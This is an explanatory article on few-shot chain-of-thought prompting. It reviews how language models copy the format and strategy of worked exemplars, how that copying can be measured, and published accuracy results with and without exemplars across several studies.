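# Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting and how models copy the reasoning of their examples

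## What few-shot chain-of-thought prompting is, and what it means to copy a strategy

In few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, the user gives a language model a few problems similar to the question they want answered, then the question itself. Each example problem comes with its answer and the reasoning that leads to it. Because the model continues the text it receives, it tends to write out its own reasoning before it answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues introduced the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) and tested it on arithmetic, commonsense questions and small puzzles with letters and coins.

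A solved problem placed in the prompt this way is called an exemplar. Exemplars can help, but they can also lead a model to use a method that suits them but not the question that follows. Researchers disagree about how strong this effect is. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) concluded that recent strong models tend to ignore the content of exemplars in mathematics. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that exemplars drew models away from scientific formulas they could otherwise recall. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a model can take several things from an exemplar, and a study that looks for one may miss another.

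### In-context learning

Fine-tuning adapts a trained language model to a task by changing its numerical weights, usually through further training on thousands of labelled examples. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, and the model adapts to the task from the text of the prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, studied this in three settings with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. Zero-shot prompts held only an instruction, one-shot prompts added a single exemplar, and few-shot prompts held as many exemplars as would fit, typically 10 to 100. For translation, a few-shot prompt might list some English words with their French equivalents and end with an English word for the model to translate. The adaptation lasts only while the list is in the prompt.

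It is less clear whether "learning" is the right word. Brown and colleagues chose terms that leave open whether the model learns a new task from the exemplars or recognises one from training. The second reading is more natural for simple arithmetic, because three addition problems can hardly teach a large model to add. They can indicate that the prompt calls for addition, but that indication is wrong if the next question needs subtraction.

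### The prompt

In ordinary few-shot prompting, each exemplar is a question and its answer. Wei and colleagues added a chain of thought between the two, a series of intermediate reasoning steps that leads to the answer. An exemplar that includes a chain of thought is a worked exemplar, and one with only the question and answer is a bare exemplar. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) likewise distinguishes few-shot prompts for direct answers from those for chain of thought.

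The best-known worked example is about tennis balls. Roger has 5 and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, and the question is how many he has now. The solution given is that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and 5 + 6 = 11, and it ends with "The answer is 11." A new question follows, about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. In Wei and colleagues' illustration, the model writes 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answers 9. When the example contains only Roger's question and the answer 11, the model answers 27, and its output doesn't show which steps, if any, produced that number.

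The actual prompts were longer than the illustration. Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked examples by hand and used the same eight for four of their five sets of arithmetic problems.

A prompt can also do without exemplars. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, began the model's answer with the words "Let's think step by step" and left the rest to the model. This is zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting. Applied to the apples, the four kinds of prompt look like this:

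| Kind of prompt | Before the question about apples | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, worked exemplars | Roger's question, the steps 2 × 3 = 6 and 5 + 6 = 11, the answer 11 | An empty space for the answer |
| Few-shot, bare exemplars | Roger's question, the answer 11 | An empty space for the answer |
| Zero-shot | Nothing | The opening words "The answer is" |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | Nothing | The opening words "Let's think step by step" |

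Kojima and colleagues' method needed two passes. In the first, the model wrote its reasoning. In the second, they fed the question and the reasoning back with an added phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model completed it. Exemplars make the second pass unnecessary because each ends in the same closing sentence, and the model's output usually does too. Even so, the simple request to reason has prevailed in practice. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) prints the tennis-ball prompt and says that explicit prompting to reason later superseded it.

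Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before they answer. During training, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and outputs that end correctly become more probable. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model of this type, in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. The reasoning text that a model produces for one question is called its trace. A reasoning model's trace can run to many pages and include returns to earlier steps and corrections. Because such a model reasons without exemplars, it no longer needs a worked exemplar to prompt it to reason. An exemplar still supplies a format and a method, and the model may adopt either.

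### Where exemplars act

Let x stand for the question, D for the exemplars, z for the reasoning and y for the answer. The model writes its text from left to right, reasoning first, so the probability of a particular trace together with a particular answer splits into two factors:

p(z, y | x, D) = p(z | x, D) · p(y | x, z, D)

*Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes chain-of-thought prompting in this form, using different symbols. The equation is the product rule of probability, so it holds regardless of how models work. When the exemplars are bare and the model answers directly, there is no z, and only p(y | x, D) remains.

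The first factor covers writing the reasoning. Exemplars can affect whether the model reasons at all, how long it reasons, what notation it uses, and which method it follows. The second factor covers turning that reasoning into an answer. Exemplars can affect how the model does this, for instance whether it gives a bare number or a letter from a list of options. The model could in principle also depart from its reasoning and give an answer that merely resembles those in the exemplars.

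How much the exemplars can directly affect the answer in the second stage depends on how the reasoning ends. In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) work mainly with the case in which the trace z fully determines the answer. If z ends by stating that the answer is (a), then p(y | x, z, D) is 1 for (a) and 0 for everything else. The exemplars can then change the answer only by changing the reasoning, so the trace is the place to look for copying.

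Most experiments report only the answer, and its probability is a sum over every trace that could lead to it:

p(y | x, D) = Σ_z p(z | x, D) · p(y | x, z, D)

Researchers can't add up all possible texts, so they sample. Self-consistency, from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), samples varied traces for one question and returns the answer they reach most often. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) applies the same view to reasoning models and notes that many distinct traces may lead to one answer. Exemplars may therefore shift a model from one method to another without changing the sum or the measured accuracy, which complicates the study of copying.

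### What a model can take from an exemplar

The most superficial thing a model can copy from its exemplars is the answer format. Cheng and colleagues found that this mattered a good deal on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Common scoring programs for GSM8K take the last number in the output as the answer, but models without exemplars often put their answer inside a "boxed" expression that the programs misread. Exemplars got the models to use the expected format, which raised scores without improving the reasoning.

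Kojima and colleagues had found something similar when they placed exemplars from the wrong task, multiple-choice commonsense questions, before arithmetic problems. When the arithmetic was also multiple-choice, accuracy rose from 22.4% with no exemplars to 31.9%, compared with 39.0% with proper worked exemplars. When the arithmetic called for a number, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 27.0%, compared with 88.2% with proper exemplars. They took this as a sign that models mostly pick up the repeated format. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two gains are almost equal in percentage points (9.5 and 9.3). The gains differ only as shares of the gain from proper exemplars, a little over half in the first case and about an eighth in the second.

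A model can also copy the wording and step pattern of its exemplars, for example by matching their sentence length, writing one equation per line, or using three steps because the exemplars did. *Text and Patterns* (2022) varies the symbols, patterns and text of exemplars separately. Cheng and colleagues suspected this kind of copying in one small model, Ministral-8B, which seemed to adopt the simplified reasoning of its exemplars.

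The strategy is the method used in an exemplar, apart from its wording, numbers and layout. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports a case in which an exemplar and the question both contained the phrase "digits 1–8". The model copied the exemplar's trick for making two numbers nearly equal, but the question was about divisibility by 22, where the trick was no use.

A model may keep the closing sentence and rhythm of its exemplars while solving the problem another way, or it may use their method in its own words. The apples problem is an example of the first. Roger's problem takes a multiplication and an addition, while the cafeteria's takes a subtraction and an addition, and the model used the right operations while keeping the exemplar's style. But both solutions follow the story in order and keep a running total, so one could also say that the model copied the strategy. Both descriptions are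 accurate because a strategy can be described more or less specifically. An experimenter therefore has to decide what counts as the same strategy before counting anything.

### When copying does harm

Strategy copying means using the exemplars' strategy on a question because the exemplars showed it, whether or not it fits. Often it does fit, and copying is what the user wants. For example, Wei and colleagues asked models to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". They called this a toy task because the exemplars already contain the full structure of the solution, and the model only has to repeat the steps with new letters.

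Psychologists call the unwanted kind of copying in people mental set, the habit of staying with a method that has worked before. In Abraham Luchins's 1942 experiments, people measured out quantities of water with three jars. They could solve all five practice problems by filling jar B, then pouring off enough to fill jar A once and jar C twice. They then had to solve a problem such as getting 18 units from jars A, B and C, which held 15, 39 and 3. Most of the practised group again computed 39 − 15 − 3 − 3, although 15 + 3 also gives 18, and nearly everyone in a group without the practice used the shorter method. The practised method did not work at all on another problem.

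Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, applied the idea to language models, using problems such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?. One can add up the left side and subtract 7, or cancel the sevens and add 5 and 9. Both methods give 14. The test had only six problems per condition, so one answer moved the score by 17 percentage points. The paper is therefore more useful for the concept than for its results.

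For a given question and set of exemplars, copying is harmful when two conditions hold: the exemplars' strategy, carried out correctly, gives a wrong answer, and the exemplars cause the model to use it instead of a strategy that would have given the right answer. A strategy that is merely longer wastes effort but is not harmful in this sense. Anyone can check the first condition by working through the problem by hand, but the second is a causal claim and needs an experiment.

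Suppose every exemplar in a prompt adds the numbers it mentions. Tom has 4 marbles and finds 3, so he has 7; Lena has 6 pencils and buys 2, so she has 8. The new question is "Ana has 12 stickers after her brother gave her 5; how many did she have before?" A model that copies the exemplars' strategy calculates 12 + 5 = 17, while the correct strategy is to subtract, 12 − 5 = 7. This question makes a good test because the two strategies give different numbers, so a reader can usually tell from the answer alone which one the model used.

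### Measuring strategy copying

Suppose the model answers 17. The exemplars may be the cause, but there are other possible causes. The words "gave her" suggest addition, so the model might have added even with no exemplars in the prompt. It might also have failed to account for the word "before". Sampling adds randomness too, so another run with the same prompt might end in 7. For the same reasons, a single 7 does not show that the exemplars had no effect.

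To test whether a model copies a strategy from its exemplars, the experimenter holds the question fixed, changes the exemplars, runs the model many times under each condition and compares how often the unsuited strategy appears. A strategy's share is the sum of p(z | x, D) over all traces z that use it, and the effect of the exemplars is the share with them minus the share without them. Luchins's unpractised group served the same purpose as the runs without exemplars.

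Suppose, using invented figures, that the model adds in 4% of runs without exemplars and in 30% of runs with the add-only exemplars. Then 26 percentage points are due to the exemplars, and the other 4 are errors we would expect from this model on this question anyway. Someone who looked only at the runs with exemplars would wrongly attribute all 30 points to the exemplars.

The number of runs matters too. If the invented percentages came from 50 runs per condition (2 additions against 15), a rough 95% interval for the difference would be 12 to 40 points. With 500 runs each, it would be about 22 to 30. Repeated runs help only if the model samples its words with some randomness. Wei et al. and Kojima et al. mostly used the most probable next word every time, so repeating a run would yield essentially the same text. The experimenter then has to use many questions with the same structure and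 compare shares across them.

The 26 points measure the effect of the exemplars as a whole. The add-only prompt also differs from the empty one in length, format and wording, and any of these might have had some influence. Isolating the effect of the strategy requires a second set of exemplars, with the same number of problems in the same style, but with some calling for addition and others for subtraction. If the model added in 6% of runs after that mixed set (again an invented figure), 24 of the 26 points would be due to the first set showing only addition.

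Accuracy can't replace this count, because it falls only if the new strategy does worse on the question than the old one, and it can rise if the old one was poor. Jang and colleagues ran the same scientific problems with no exemplars and with ten bare ones, then sorted the traces by strategy. With the exemplars, the share of traces that derived the answer from a known formula fell by 6 to 20 percentage points in each of five fields, while overall accuracy fell by only 1.4 points.

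## Accuracy with and without worked examples

Most experiments on exemplars still compare accuracy because correct answers are easy to count. The experimenter asks a model the same questions with two different prompts and sees which prompt produces more correct answers. The result depends on which prompts are compared. Wei and colleagues found that worked exemplars produced large gains over exemplars that gave only answers. When other researchers compared worked exemplars with a plain request to reason, most of the gain in mathematics disappeared.

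### The original gains

Wei and colleagues tested five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex, and Google's LaMDA, PaLM and UL2. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with bare exemplars and then with the eight worked exemplars they wrote by hand. SingleOp problems take one calculation and MultiArith problems take several. The number after a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

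| Model | GSM8K | SingleOp | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 6.7B | 4.0 → 2.4 | 13.5 → 3.9 | 4.5 → 2.8 |
| PaLM 8B | 4.9 → 4.1 | 41.8 → 46.6 | 4.2 → 15.8 |
| UL2 20B | 4.1 → 4.4 | 24.9 → 27.2 | 5.0 → 10.7 |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6 → 29.9 | 87.9 → 85.6 | 7.3 → 73.7 |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5 → 14.3 | 73.2 → 76.2 | 7.6 → 44.9 |
| GPT-3 175B | 15.6 → 46.9 | 90.9 → 88.8 | 33.8 → 91.7 |
| Codex | 19.7 → 63.1 | 93.1 → 91.8 | 44.0 → 96.2 |
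| PaLM 540B | 17.9 → 56.9 | 94.1 → 94.1 | 42.2 → 94.7 |

In the best-known of these results, chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, from 18% to 57%. The previous record of 55% came from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on such problems and paired with a second model that checked its answers.

Chain-of-thought prompting raised or lowered small models' GSM8K scores only slightly compared with answering directly. These models tended to write fluent reasoning that made no sense. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for a benefit at about 100 billion parameters, although in their own results the method tripled PaLM 62B's GSM8K score.

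On one-step problems, even the largest models gained nothing. Such problems leave little reasoning to write out, and these models already got more than 90% right. SingleOp and MultiArith are two of the four parts of the MAWPS collection. PaLM 540B's accuracy on MAWPS, a plain average of the four parts, rose from 79.2% to 93.3%. MultiArith alone accounted for about 13 of the 14 points gained, while accuracy on another part, AddSub, fell by 2 points.

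### What the written reasoning contributed

Unlike a bare exemplar, a worked one usually contains an equation. It also leads the model to write more text before it answers, which gives it more computation, and it might simply help the model recall relevant knowledge. Wei and colleagues altered the exemplars to test whether these differences explain the change in accuracy. The scores below are percentages for LaMDA 137B, and the last column is for the puzzle about joining the last letters of a name.

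| What the exemplars contained | GSM8K | MAWPS | Last letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 | 5.8 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 | – |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 | 7.2 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 43.6 | 0.0 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 | 77.5 |

Exemplars with only equations helped on the easier MAWPS problems, where the model can take the equation directly from the question, but did not help on GSM8K. In one GSM8K-style question, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the second 20. With equation-only exemplars, the model wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6. It took 25% of the minutes instead of the points, and it also miscalculated, because the expression equals 9, which is coincidentally the right answer. With full reasoning in the exemplars, it wrote 4 × 1.25 = 5 for the second half and correctly reached a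 total of 9.

In the second test, the exemplars contained as many dots as the equation had characters. This gave the model room for extra computation without reasoning in words, but accuracy didn't change. That may no longer hold, since *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that many frontier models answer more accurately after filler such as the numbers from 1 to 100.

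The test that put the reasoning after the answer is the most relevant to copying. Its exemplars showed the same methods in the same words as those with the reasoning first, but LaMDA's accuracy stayed close to its level with answer-only exemplars in arithmetic and fell to zero on the last-letter task. The methods helped only when the model wrote out the steps before its answer, which suggests that these exemplars worked by shaping the steps it wrote.

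Wei and colleagues also tested whether the gain depended on one author's writing style. Two co-authors wrote their own solutions to the same eight problems, and GSM8K accuracy was 15.5% and 17.6%, against 14.3% with the original set. A terser version by the first author gave 11.1%. Three sets of other problems, with solutions by crowd workers, gave 12.6% to 12.7%. All of these beat the 6.5% from exemplars without reasoning. Wei and colleagues concluded that the technique doesn't depend on a particular linguistic style. The results are weaker evidence that the solution strategy doesn't matter, because three people solving the same easy word problems will probably solve them in much the same way.

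Who wrote the exemplars mattered more on some other tasks. On a task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone, accuracy was 99.6% with the original exemplars and 71.4% with another author's, compared with 50% for guessing. The lower score also varied a good deal with the order of the exemplars. In a preliminary trial, Wei and colleagues tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them couldn't write exemplars that worked, but with a third's exemplars the model solved the task perfectly. The particular steps in the exemplars evidently did influence large models.

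In 2022, Wei and colleagues also read by hand the reasoning LaMDA 137B gave for 50 GSM8K problems it had answered correctly. The reasoning was sound in all but one or two cases (the main text counts two lucky answers, the appendix one). In the appendix's lucky case, 36 penguins are sunbathing, then a third go swimming and another third go inside. The model worked out that each third is 12 and gave 12 as the number still sunbathing, without subtracting anything. Chance successes like this are rare when the answer can be any number, but Wei and colleagues warned that they are much more common in multiple-choice questions.

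Of 50 wrong answers examined, 8% had only a calculation error, 16% used a wrong number in an otherwise sound solution, and 22% left out one step. The other 54% had larger errors, mostly misunderstandings of the question. One question with a missing step in its answer asked for the total number of instructions in two recipes, one with 20 and the other with twice as many. The model answered 40 because it did not add the two numbers.

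These categories describe the errors but don't explain them. GSM8K problems usually need three or four steps, while the hand-written exemplars needed about two, so a model that copied their length would leave steps out. A model that lost track of the problem could leave out the same steps. Distinguishing between these causes would require running the same questions again with longer exemplars.

### Asking for reasoning without exemplars

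Wei and colleagues reported no scores for prompts without exemplars. Kojima and colleagues did, and compared them with scores for the same eight exemplars Wei and colleagues had used, all on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On GSM8K, the model scored 15.6% when the exemplars gave only answers and 48.7% when they included worked reasoning, a gain of 33 points. With no exemplars and only the words "Let's think step by step", it scored 40.7%. Asking the model to reason, without showing it any examples, therefore achieved about 25 of the 33 points.

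Exemplars still gave GPT-3 an advantage of 8 points, and the gap was wider for PaLM 540B, which scored 56.9% with exemplars and 43.0% without. GPT-3 scored only 41.3% with two exemplars, so most of its gain came from the other six. Kojima and colleagues also noticed that the model made different kinds of mistakes under the two prompts, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. On MultiArith without exemplars, it sometimes reached the right answer but kept going and changed it to a wrong one, and sometimes only restated the question. With exemplars, it tended to fail when it wrote an expression combining three numbers, such as (3 + 2) × 4.

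Two years later, *To CoT or not to CoT?* compared reasoning with direct answers in 14 models on 20 datasets. Reasoning helped mainly in mathematics and formal logic. An appendix repeats the comparison for 10 of the models with examples in the prompt, and the same tasks benefited, usually by similar amounts. The one clear exception was a set of story problems about how best to assign people to jobs.

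That appendix is about whether exemplars change how much reasoning helps. The paper's tables also show whether exemplars change accuracy itself. The scores below are for reasoning without exemplars and then with worked ones. MATH is a set of competition problems, and ContextHub tests logical deduction.

| Model | GSM8K (8 exemplars) | MATH (4) | ContextHub, easier deduction (3) | Job assignment (1) |
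|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.6 → 29.0 | 4.2 → 4.7 | 47.7 → 34.7 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.4 → 86.4 | 47.2 → 41.2 | 50.7 → 73.0 | 44.0 → 59.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 → 96.1 | 64.4 → 61.9 | 53.8 → 67.5 | 65.2 → 89.2 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 94.6 → 93.2 | 63.5 → 65.3 | 51.5 → 70.7 | 58.0 → 56.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.1 → 94.2 | 69.6 → 71.7 | 49.3 → 59.2 | 61.2 → 75.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 91.4 → 90.6 | 54.5 → 54.7 | 47.3 → 89.3 | 48.8 → 90.0 |

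In mathematics, most of the differences are small. The largest is on GSM8K for Llama 3.1 70B, which without exemplars scored no better than the much smaller model in its family. That looks more like a problem with the output format than a lack of ability. In the two right-hand columns, though, exemplars often made a large difference.

On the job-assignment task, the study also tested a bare exemplar. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, one worked exemplar raised accuracy from 48.8% to 90.0%. One bare exemplar barely changed the accuracy of direct answers, which was 55.2% without it and 54.4% with it. The gain must have come from the written steps, or at least from seeing them while reasoning, and hardly from the answer format. *To CoT or not to CoT?* suggests that the final step of this task is hard to describe in an instruction and easier to grasp from an example. If so, Gemini did better because it copied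 the example's strategy.

### A scoring fault and what remained after its correction

Cheng and colleagues made the most thorough comparison in mathematics. They tested open models from 2024 on the full test sets of GSM8K (1,319 problems) and MATH (5,000 problems). The models were Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), two sizes of Gemma 2, and Ministral-8B. They also tested two older models, Llama 2 7B and the first Qwen 7B. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, so the comparison measured the effect of adding exemplars to that instruction.

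When Cheng and colleagues scored the boxed answer on GSM8K, accuracy was higher without exemplars than with the eight exemplars from 2022. The exemplars had seemed to help because of the last-number scoring described in the previous section. In one case, a model correctly boxed 6 but kept writing, and was marked wrong because the last number in its response was 12.

That first result is slightly biased against exemplars, because Cheng and colleagues corrected only the scores without them. Models with exemplars usually ended on the boxed answer anyway, so the fault probably lowered their scores only a little. In the later experiments, Cheng and colleagues corrected all the scores.

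In those experiments, Cheng and colleagues drew eight exemplars per question from the benchmarks' training data, either at random or with one of six published selection rules (a later section explains these rules). For most models on both benchmarks, every rule did about as well as using no exemplars, or worse. On GSM8K, the rule that prefers long solutions beat using no exemplars for two models when it picked four or six exemplars, but only by around 0.2 percentage points, which is two or three problems out of 1,319. On MATH, nearly every combination scored lower than using no exemplars.

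The weaker models, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and the first Qwen 7B, improved markedly with exemplars, while Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B did best without them. Cheng and colleagues concluded that exemplars supply steps that weak models can't produce alone but newer models have learned in training. This would explain why earlier studies found gains from selecting exemplars carefully. The Llama 2 result is uncertain, however, because in *To CoT or not to CoT?* the same model scored 29.6% on GSM8K without exemplars and 29.0% with eight. Whether an older model benefits may depend on how the rest of the prompt is worded.

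To test whether the usual exemplars were too simple for strong models, Cheng and colleagues replaced the solutions with ones written by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model, or by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. One question about a 360-piece jigsaw puzzle takes only one addition and one division, but R1's solution runs to several paragraphs, including a check midway through that the question was read correctly. Because R1's solutions were so long, the prompts held at most four R1 exemplars.

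The three Qwen2.5 models in this test generally did better with the new exemplars than with the standard eight. In most configurations they did no better than without exemplars, but there were a few exceptions, such as Qwen2.5-72B on MATH with six solutions by Qwen2.5-Max. Cheng and colleagues saw no sign that the models copied R1's checking of its own work. Studies that gave reasoning models long worked solutions have reached conflicting results, which a later section discusses.

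### Whether strong models ignore exemplars

From these results and three further tests, Cheng and colleagues concluded that strong models tend to ignore the content of exemplars and focus on the instruction. This is a stronger claim than saying exemplars don't help.

The first of the three tests masked parts of the eight standard exemplars with "xxx", starting with the question, then the solution as well, and finally the closing phrase "So the answer is". GSM8K accuracy fell at each stage, ending at the level without exemplars. But this test used the original, faulty scoring, so the fall shows that models gradually lost the answer format and provides little evidence about their reasoning.

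The second test scored answers correctly and damaged the example solutions more thoroughly. Cheng and colleagues replaced half of the words with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word. In most settings, Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters did about as well as before, and the largest sometimes did slightly better with half the words replaced. A shuffled R1 solution is gibberish, so these models didn't depend on the solutions to get their answers.

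However, a model may still follow its exemplars even if its accuracy doesn't depend on them. The intact exemplars had brought little or no benefit, so damaging them could remove little. A model might also disregard a gibberish solution but follow a readable one. Testing whether models ignore exemplars requires readable solutions that use another method.

In the third test, Cheng and colleagues examined attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier words as it produces the next one. Each layer of a model has several attention heads, each with its own weights. They mapped the weights of one head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B for one GSM8K question. The weights were low on the exemplars and higher on the question and instruction. Averages over the heads in every layer looked similar, as did a map for MATH.

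However, low weights on many words can add up. The maps use a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1, on which a word with one ten-thousandth of the total attention appears at about 0.39. A thousand exemplar words at that level would together receive a tenth of the attention. The exemplars can also act indirectly, because earlier layers carry information from them into the words of the later question, which the model then attends to.

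Cheng and colleagues' other findings fit poorly with the idea that models ignore exemplars altogether. Exemplars reliably changed the format of answers. The content of their reasoning made some difference too, because solutions by stronger models gave better results than the standard ones.

As mentioned earlier, they remarked that Ministral-8B seemed to adopt its exemplars' simplified reasoning. If they are right, at least one recent model followed its exemplars closely enough to hurt its accuracy, rather than ignoring them. The evidence is thin, because they were interpreting accuracy scores still affected by the scoring fault and gave no count of how many traces took a simplified path. Still, such an effect would be easy to miss in a model whose average accuracy held steady.

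The evidence supports a narrower conclusion well, which is that worked exemplars rarely made capable open models of 2024 more accurate on these two mathematics benchmarks than a clear instruction did. Cheng and colleagues limit their findings to mathematics, and the deduction and job-assignment results above are a good reason to do so.

### Comparisons from 2026

Researchers have mostly tested exemplars with newer models on other kinds of task. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 predict which of two research ideas would do better. Adding three exemplars changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point at each of three levels of reasoning effort. Accuracy rose from 57.7% to 57.9% with low effort and fell from 61.1% to 60.4% with high effort. This matches the pattern Cheng and colleagues found, but saturation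 can't explain it here because there was plenty of room for improvement.

Four exemplars helped more often on the text classification tasks in *TextReasoningBench* (2026). They raised GPT-5.2's score at sorting news articles by topic from 86.7 to 88.1 out of 100 when it reasoned before answering. It gained more on subjective tasks such as detecting sarcasm. The much smaller Qwen3-8B's scores often rose by more than a tenth, although its direct answers got worse on one task, sorting questions by type. A strong model may solve equations better than any exemplar can demonstrate, but without exemplars it may still label sarcasm differently from the people who made the dataset.

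Dwivedi and Soni (2026) found larger swings in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* They had five models sort the same kind of news articles by topic, with zero to eight bare exemplars and no reasoning allowed. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed and false assignments to each topic. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.91 with no exemplars, 0.64 with two and 0.79 with five. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.53 with none to 0.86 with one, then fell to 0.55 with eight.

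Dwivedi and Soni also found that their first scoring program failed to recognise many of Llama 3.3 70B's answers. The figures above come from a corrected program, but they may still understate the model's accuracy somewhat. The model could write only 20 tokens (words or parts of words), so an answer that began with an explanation might have ended before it named a topic. The study used only 200 articles and no reasoning, so it is more useful as a warning about scoring than as a guide to worked exemplars.

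*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the idea that strong models ignore exemplars, because it includes the Qwen2.5 family that Cheng and colleagues relied on. Qwen2.5 32B scored 79.1% without exemplars and between 37.3% and 99.2% with them, depending on the make-up of the set. The newer Qwen3.5 9B scored 84.5% without exemplars and between 46.1% and 93.9% with them. The task was far easier than competition mathematics, as even Llama 2 7B scored 93.6% without exemplars. Exemplars can therefore have little effect on a model family's accuracy in one setting and a large effect in another.

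### What an average leaves out

Exemplars can appear to do nothing if they help a model with some questions and hurt it on as many others, because its average accuracy stays the same. In Cheng and colleagues' own data, Llama 3.1 8B had almost identical accuracy on GSM8K with no exemplars and with eight, but it often failed on different problems. It got 91 problems wrong both times, 92 wrong only without exemplars and 91 wrong only with them.

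Accuracy thus differed by only one problem, but the outcome changed on 183, or about one in seven. Cheng and colleagues saw similar patterns in other models. They argued that average accuracy is still a valid measure of a prompt's influence because the totals hardly differ. That is reasonable for someone choosing a prompt. If the problems are treated as a random sample, the counts are consistent with a net effect of at most about 2 points in either direction. But the 183 changed outcomes are better evidence of whether exemplars influence the model than the one-problem difference in accuracy.

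The flipped outcomes don't prove that the model copied the examples' strategy either. The model always chose its most probable next word, and with that procedure a trivial change to a prompt can lead to a different solution. Adding a line break or rewording the instruction might also have flipped dozens of outcomes.

High accuracy without exemplars also hides how much they help. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, GPT-4o solved 95.8% of GSM8K without exemplars, so exemplars could have added at most about 4 points, or some 55 problems. Wei and colleagues found the same limit in 2022 on one-step problems, where models already above 90% had little room to improve.

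A steady 95% doesn't prove that a model isn't copying its exemplars, even though a score that high has plenty of room to fall. The exemplars in these tests were ordinary school problems or came from the benchmark's own training data, and their methods usually suited the questions. A model that faithfully copied them would therefore lose very little accuracy, and could score the same 95% as one that ignored them.

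## Experiments that alter the exemplars

To find out which part of the exemplars matters, researchers change one property of them, keep the test questions the same, and check what gets worse in the model's output. For example, they might replace every number in the solutions or shuffle the sentences. Comparing prompts with and without exemplars can't isolate a single property in this way. If accuracy holds after the change, the model didn't need the original property to answer those questions. If accuracy falls, the model's reasoning often shows what went wrong.

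The best-known result is that exemplars with nonsensical reasoning work nearly as well as exemplars with valid reasoning. It comes from 2022 and 2023 studies of models that are now old, such as Codex, PaLM and successors of GPT-3. Other experiments have narrowed the claim considerably.

Two related studies altered the reasoning supplied for the current question rather than the exemplars, so they provide little evidence about copying from exemplars. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, inserted errors into the reasoning for a problem and had 13 models complete it. Arithmetic errors reduced the accuracy of small models by 50 to 60%, and larger models lost less. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that such losses depend heavily on whether the supplied reasoning states an answer. Corrupting the last third of a solution lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5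 3B by 76 percentage points if the solution ended with a stated answer, and by 4 points if Garcia had removed that statement.

### Changing the numbers, equations and words

*Text and Patterns* divides a worked exemplar into three parts. Symbols are the things the model reasons about, such as numbers, dates or athletes. Patterns are the ways symbols combine, such as equations or a fixed form of argument. Text is everything else. The main experiments used PaLM 62B. The table shows a shortened exemplar about Shawn, who has five toys and gets two more from each parent. It also gives the model's GSM8K score after each change was made to all the exemplars.

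| Change | Solution in the exemplar | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shawn starts with 5 toys. Two from each parent make 4 more. 5 + 4 = 9 | 27.4 |
| Decimals for whole numbers | He starts with 5.5 toys. 2.5 from each parent make 5 more. 5.5 + 5 = 10.5 | 28.2 |
| Greek letters for numbers | He starts with α toys. β from each parent make λ more. α + λ = π | 25.7 |
| False equations | The sums are wrong, as in 5 + 3 = 7 | 24.4 |
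| Unusual word order | "With 5 toys, Shawn started", and so on | 23.2 |
| No final equation | He starts with 5 toys. Two from each parent make 4 more | 21.5 |
| Other people and objects | Teddy starts with 5 cookies. Two each from Jenna and Rehan make 4 more. 5 + 4 = 9 | 16.6 |
| Equation only | 5 + (2 × 2) = 9 | 10.0 |
| No reasoning | – | 10.1 |

Replacing the numbers in the exemplars with Greek letters lowered the model's score by less than 2 points, so the model evidently didn't need actual numbers there. This result is weak evidence about whether it needed correct reasoning, because the letters appeared in the exemplar's question too, which left the solution correct but more general. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) raised this objection to most of the changes in the study in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*.

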